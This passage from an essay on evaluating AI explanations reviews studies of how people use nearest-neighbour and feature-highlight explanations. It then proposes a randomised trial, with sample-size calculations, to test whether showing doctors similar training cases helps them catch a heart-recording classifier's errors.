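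Both difficulties apply to the heart patient with the small notch, whose nearest neighbours are probably normal recordings that the model classified correctly. A doctor who also misses the notch will see the combination that most often led people to accept a wrong answer.

In Suresh and colleagues' experiment, one class of abnormal heartbeat made up only 2.7 percent of the training data, and the network classified about 70 percent of these beats correctly. There were too few good neighbours to fill the list, so participants sometimes saw beats that did not resemble the query. They did not consider that the training data might contain too few similar beats, but they understood once the researchers explained it. Showing how many training cases each class has would be a simple improvement.

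People may also not read the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked participants to predict whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with a model's suggestion. The analysis covers 283 people, most of whom saw feature-based explanations. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87 percent of those tested missed it.

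The instruction was well hidden, and in every such case the model agreed with the participant's first choice. Participants generally paid less attention when the model agreed with them, taking about 46 percent less time over their final decision. Examples may affect people differently from feature scores, but a doctor who already believes a recording is normal has little reason to study three neighbours that support the same conclusion.

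### What an explanation contains and what people use

When an explanation fails to help, it may have contained too little information, or people may not have used what it contained. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, separate these possibilities with decision theory. Let $s$ be the unknown truth, $a$ a decision and $u(a,s)$ the score for making that decision when $s$ is true. The best average score that anyone could achieve from a signal $V$ is

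$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

The value of an explanation on its own is the score an ideal reader gets using only the explanation, minus the best score without any signal. If half of a website's hotel reviews are fake, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. An explanation that raises an ideal reader's accuracy to 0.7 is therefore worth 0.2. Researchers can compare this figure with the improvement that real people achieve.

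Guo and colleagues consider an ideal reader who knows how every input relates to the correct answer. They prove that an explanation adds nothing once this reader has the input and the prediction, because a program computed the explanation from those two. Real people lack some of this knowledge, and labelled examples can teach them part of it, as the leaf photographs probably did.

They applied the method to an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The explanations were two nearest-neighbour reviews, highlights on words that mattered to a model, or highlights on random words. An ideal reader who combined the neighbours or the real highlights with people's unaided judgements could have gained roughly 10 to 16 percentage points.

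| Explanation | Improvement in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Real highlights | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Nearest neighbours | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Random highlights | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

People improved when they saw the neighbours, which contained useful information. But random highlights helped almost as much, so the improvement does not prove that people used that information. Any addition to the screen might have made them read more carefully. If the experiment had only compared showing neighbours with showing no explanation, the neighbours would have seemed to cause the whole eight-point improvement.

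An explanation can also contain information that its readers already have. In a demonstration with chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour examples contained more useful information than two feature-importance methods, but the examples added little to decisions derived from radiologists' reports. These estimates depend on how the researchers group similar texts or images, because no dataset is large enough to treat every X-ray as a separate signal. Even so, a hospital could make such estimates before recruiting doctors for a study, and drop any explanation that could not improve their decisions even if they used it perfectly.

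### A test for the heart model

To find out whether seeing three neighbours helps doctors catch the heart model's errors, the hospital should assign doctors at random to three groups. The first sees only each recording and the model's prediction. The second also sees the three nearest neighbours, with their labels and the model's predictions for them. Instead of the neighbours, the third sees three random recordings from the predicted class in the same layout. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether random recordings have the same effect as the nearest neighbours.

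The hospital should choose the test recordings by form and by whether the model classified them correctly, because a random sample would contain too few errors. The model made about 75 errors on the 2,000 recordings in the audit, so each doctor would have to read about 270 random recordings to see ten errors, and more than 10,000 to see ten errors on the rare form. The model misclassified 57 of the 60 extra recordings of the rare form, so the test also needs other unusual recordings that the model classified correctly. Otherwise, doctors could do well by rejecting the prediction whenever a trace looks odd.

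The number of doctors depends on the size of the effect. Suppose doctors without an explanation accept 60 percent of the wrong predictions on the rare form, and the hospital wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop to 40 percent. With the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times0.4+0.4\times0.6)}{(0.6-0.4)^2}\approx 94$$

independent decisions. Decisions by the same doctor are not independent. If each doctor judges ten such recordings and the correlation between those decisions is 0.1, the requirement grows by a factor of $1+9\times0.1=1.9$, to about 180 decisions or 18 doctors in each group. An experiment with 14 participants in total could easily miss an effect of this size.

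A test with many errors can make people more suspicious than they would be at work. Ford and Keane's participants saw a wrong classification 43 percent of the time, and Kenny and colleagues found that trust fell as errors became more common. The hospital can reduce this suspicion by mixing the errors with a larger number of ordinary recordings and not telling doctors after each decision whether they were right. The doctors should also diagnose the same recordings without the model in an earlier session, so that the hospital can separate the model's errors they would have caught alone from those they also make themselves.

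In a separate part of the test, doctors should predict the model's output for new recordings, half of which the model gets wrong. Doctors can also rate the explanations, but the hospital should not base its decision to use the explanations on these ratings.

The main results are the share of wrong predictions that doctors accept and the share of correct predictions that they reject, reported separately for each form of the disorder. Suppose that showing doctors the neighbours lowers the share of wrong predictions they accept from 50 to 30 percent for the common form but raises it from 60 to 80 percent for the rare form. Because few patients have the rare form, an average over all patients would barely reflect the increase. The hospital could not fix this by withholding the neighbours for patients with the rare form, because nobody knows in advance which patients those are.
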